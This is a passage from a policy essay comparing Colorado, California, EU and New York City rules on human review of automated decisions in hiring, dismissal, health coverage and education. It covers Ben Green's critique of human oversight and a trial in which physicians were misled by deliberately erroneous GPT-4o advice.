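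The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also make the explanations more useful. An employer that cited only its "internal standards or policies" would not have given an adequate reason. If a score was one of the main reasons, the employer would have to disclose it and the personal data behind it. An applicant who learned, for example, that she scored 41 because of her employment history would have something specific to contest.

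The act has large gaps in education and health care. Schools can use their existing procedures for inspecting and amending student records instead of setting up a new review. The act probably doesn't cover an ordinary essay mark, but it might cover one that decided a scholarship. It exempts most hospitals, clinics and health plans, except as employers, though they still have to give patients a general notice that they use such technology.

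Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement it in the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. That seems very little for a law that covers employers, landlords, lenders and schools across the state.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act," on September 30, 2026, after vetoing a broader bill in 2025. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

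The reviewer can corroborate the decision with personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work, but also with the data that the system itself used. This is a weakness because that data may be wrong. For example, if a warehouse scanner misses a third of an employee's parcels for a week and the system flags the employee as slow, the scanner data will appear to confirm the decision. The reviewer might learn of the fault by asking the supervisor, but the law doesn't require this.

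The National Law Review points out that the act doesn't define "primarily relies". A manager who follows a system's recommendation may believe he made the decision himself, as many of the recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues did. The act partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system in the decision, the employer has to prove that it either didn't primarily rely on the system or followed the rules. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, and public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

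An employee who loses a job in this way gets a written notice that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the output. The notice has to include a contact for questions, and the employee can request a description of the data used. But the notice doesn't have to include what the reviewer looked at or for how long, which the employee would need to know to judge whether the review was genuine.

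The legislature narrowed the bill considerably. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) analysed a version that also covered "deactivation", which means removing workers from an app or platform. Earlier drafts would also have let workers sue for damages themselves and obtain a copy of their data from the last 12 months.

None of the act's review rules apply to hiring. One practical reason may be that employers reject far more applicants than they dismiss employees. But dismissed employees usually know what happened and can often point to their own record, whereas rejected applicants rarely learn why they failed. If the aim is to catch errors that would otherwise stay hidden, hiring arguably needs review more than dismissal does.

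California's SB 1120, a health insurance law in force since January 1, 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to decide whether care is medically necessary. Insurers can use AI in the process, but it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The tool must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups.

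Of the four laws, SB 1120 is the strictest about who decides, because it requires a clinician to make the decision rather than check one. How much this matters in practice depends on how the insurer organises the work. A physician who sees the AI's summary and a suggested denial is formally making a fresh decision, but is as tempted to agree as any other reviewer. In 2026, Colorado passed a separate law on AI in coverage decisions, HB 26-1139, which the National Law Review lists as taking effect in January 2027.

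### Green's objection

Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that nearly all of them assume people can oversee algorithms in ways that research suggests they can't. He sorted the policies into three types and found a different weakness in each.

Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Green argues that almost any human involvement avoids such a rule, so it may encourage organisations to add a reviewer who approves everything. Some newer rules have the same weakness. According to the National Law Review, California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Many of the older laws also let people request human intervention after an automated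 decision, but this leaves the work to people the decision has already harmed, many of whom won't know how to ask or be able to afford it. The same problem may have deterred some parents in Dallas from risking $50 on a rescore.

Another 14 emphasise human discretion, usually by stressing that staff can override the algorithm. Green cites evidence from several fields that they override it badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. By contrast, judges in several American jurisdictions often ignored recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In experiments, people followed bad algorithmic advice and rejected good advice because they couldn't tell which was which.

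The last seven require "meaningful" oversight, but Green objects that none of them defines the word. They do suggest that reviewers should understand how the algorithm works, avoid depending on it and be free to disagree with it. But judges are already free to disagree, and many use that freedom badly.

Green argues, more seriously, that oversight can do harm even when the reviewer doesn't, because it makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when passing sentence. The court acknowledged that COMPAS was imperfect but allowed its use because judges would exercise discretion. COMPAS's developer also admitted that the tool could be wrong and said that staff should override it where appropriate.

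If something goes wrong, the vendor can blame the agency, and the agency can blame the employee who approved the decision. That employee has the least influence over the software but gets the most responsibility for its errors. Everyone else can point to the reviewer as proof that the system was safe, so nobody asks whether the agency should have bought it. On this view, a law that requires a reviewer may leave people worse off than no law, because a faulty system might have faced more resistance without the law.

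Green's argument is strong, and the Washington experiment on biased hiring advice later produced the kind of result he would have predicted. But some of his evidence is harder to interpret than the rest. A false facial recognition match is clearly an error, but a judge who detains someone the algorithm would have released may put more weight on public safety, and nobody can find out what that defendant would have done if released. The racial differences at equal risk scores are much harder to defend.

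Green also acknowledges counterevidence. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors when they decided which reports of neglect to investigate. The Danish recruiters who improved the gender balance of an algorithm's list are another example. So people can sometimes oversee algorithms, but a law can't safely assume that they will.

### Physicians who saw wrong advice

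Medicine is a good test of Green's objection because physicians train for years and have a professional duty to think for themselves, and because experts can settle the diagnosis in a written case beforehand. Green cites a 2020 study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. The study predates chatbots, whose fluent explanations may be more persuasive than a bare prediction.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this with an LLM in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases, with GPT-4o recommendations that were optional to consult. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using LLMs, which included judging their output critically. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six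 cases. They added none for the other half.

The physicians who saw the errors scored about 73 percent on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 percent for the others. If they matched the others on the three cases with sound advice, they must have averaged about 61 percent on the three with wrong advice, since the average of 85 and 61 is 73. These physicians had authority, training and a warning that LLMs make mistakes, but the wrong advice still seems to have misled many of them.

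The trial can't show that they would have done better alone, because every physician had access to an LLM. Part of the gap may come from losing the benefit of good advice rather than from the harm of bad advice. Suppose that physicians working alone would have scored 80 percent. Good advice would then raise their score by 5 points and bad advice would lower it by 19. On average, the LLM would help as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 21 percent of cases, because

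85 − 24 × 0.21 ≈ 80.

A hospital needs to know how often its LLM is wrong to judge whether its physicians and the LLM work well together, and having a reviewer doesn't provide that figure.

The trial was small, used written cases and had no consequences for real patients. GPT-4o is now an old model. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but this could make physicians less watchful, and the remaining errors may be harder to notice. Diagnosing a patient also differs from checking an LLM judge's verdict on somebody else's answer. Still, the result weakens the case for any law that relies on training alone.

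### What might make review work

The most common reply to Green is that oversight fails because organisations do it badly, and would work if reviewers had enough authority, time, training and information. The four laws provide these conditions very unevenly.

All four give somebody the authority to reject the system's output. That authority is necessary but, as Green's judges show, far from sufficient. A recruiter may have it on paper and still hesitate to use it if a manager asks about every override but never about approvals. Colorado's draft rule that the reviewer should not work under the original decision-maker would help with this.

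None of the laws sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. A physician who decides 200 coverage requests in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. That may be enough for a routine scan, but probably not for a patient with a long history. A caseload limit would not account for differences between cases, but an inspector could check it much more easily than whether a reviewer "defaulted" to the system.

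The AI Act and Colorado's law both require training. The physicians' trial suggests that general training in the limits of LLMs isn't enough. Training on a particular system's faults may work better, but someone has to discover those faults first. For example, reviewers could be warned that a system often marks down proofs that differ from the reference solution.

To be well informed, a reviewer needs to see the original evidence, ideally before seeing the software's output. Colorado requires access to the evidence, but none of the four laws clearly requires reviewers to see it first, which is the usual remedy for anchoring. The Colorado draft comes closest, because its reviewer can work without the software's help. A reviewer under SB 947 could hardly do this, because the task is to corroborate an output the reviewer has already seen.

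An organisation could also test its reviewers by mixing 50 recommendations it knows are wrong into their normal workload and withdrawing them before they affect anyone. If a reviewer overruled only ten, the review would be catching about a fifth of such errors. These tests would address Green's complaint that policies rarely rest on evidence, and they would let an inspector measure compliance with Colorado's ban on defaulting to the system. Reviewers might dislike hidden tests, but airport security and radiology departments use similar ones.

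Green proposes institutional oversight, which moves the main check from the individual decision to the choice to use the algorithm. He does not want to abolish human review or ban algorithms. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suited the decision, and give evidence that any human oversight worked and that the algorithm improved people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval.

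The proposal is clearly right in part. Correcting or rejecting a biased LLM judge once protects everyone, while a reviewer has to notice the bias again in every case. The proposal also puts responsibility on the people who choose the software. Colorado's law does a little of this too, by dividing fault in discrimination cases between the vendor and the organisation that uses the software, and by voiding most contract terms that would pass one side's liability to the other.

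But Green designed the proposal for public bodies. A school district could hold a public vote on machine grading, but it is unclear who would vote on a private company's recruitment software. The proposal would also need to deal with model updates. Approval could take months, so the evidence would often describe a model no longer in use.

Institutional oversight can't replace individual review. An LLM judge that is right 98 percent of the time may deserve approval, but people misjudged in the other 2 percent of cases still need a way to challenge the result. Review on request works well for this, because the people affected have a reason to look for mistakes and may have information that the software lacks. It is a poor way to find out whether the software works, and lawmakers are mistaken when they use it for that.

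### Whether the laws require an audit

None of the four laws requires an audit in which experts label a chosen sample and compare their decisions with the system's, but two require something related.

In health care, SB 1120 comes closest to requiring an expert audit. Insurers must periodically review the tool's performance, use and outcomes, and revise it to make it as accurate and reliable as possible. Regulators can also inspect the tool. But the law doesn't specify who must do the review, how many cases it must cover or what counts as a correct decision. An insurer could compare the tool with its own physicians' past denials, and the tool would score very well if those physicians had mostly followed it.

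The AI Act places most of the duty on developers, who must test a high-risk system against measures chosen in advance, state its accuracy in the instructions and keep monitoring it after the sale. For most uses in education and employment, the developer checks its own compliance, with no outside auditor. The organisation that uses the system must monitor it according to the instructions. These requirements are useful, but the large differences in marking accuracy between three British universities suggest that a test on the developer's data may be a poor guide to a system's accuracy at a particular school.

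Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a stronger rule but never took effect. It would have required many organisations to assess their systems' impact and run a risk management programme. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* lists both among the duties that the 2026 act dropped. Vendors must still supply instructions for monitoring, and under the draft rules these should cover analysing aggregate data where appropriate. The 2026 act does not require employers to do that analysis.

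SB 947 does not require audits. An employer could corroborate 1,000 dismissals one by one and never notice that most of them concerned employees over 50. California's civil rights rules on employment, in force since October 2025, give employers a reason to check for such patterns. In a discrimination case, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant, including how recent and thorough the testing was and what the employer did about the results. This is a sensible incentive, though an employer might avoid testing so as not to create evidence of a bias that it would then have to fix.

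New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools within the year before an employer uses them, but it doesn't require human review of the decisions. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. It doesn't test whether the tool picks good candidates, so a tool that chose people at random would probably pass.

An employer in Colorado could partly audit its software by recording how often its reviewers change a decision and why. But the cases they review, like the rescoring requests in Texas, wouldn't be a random sample, so the employer would also have to give the reviewers some randomly chosen cases, including applicants whom the software had recommended.
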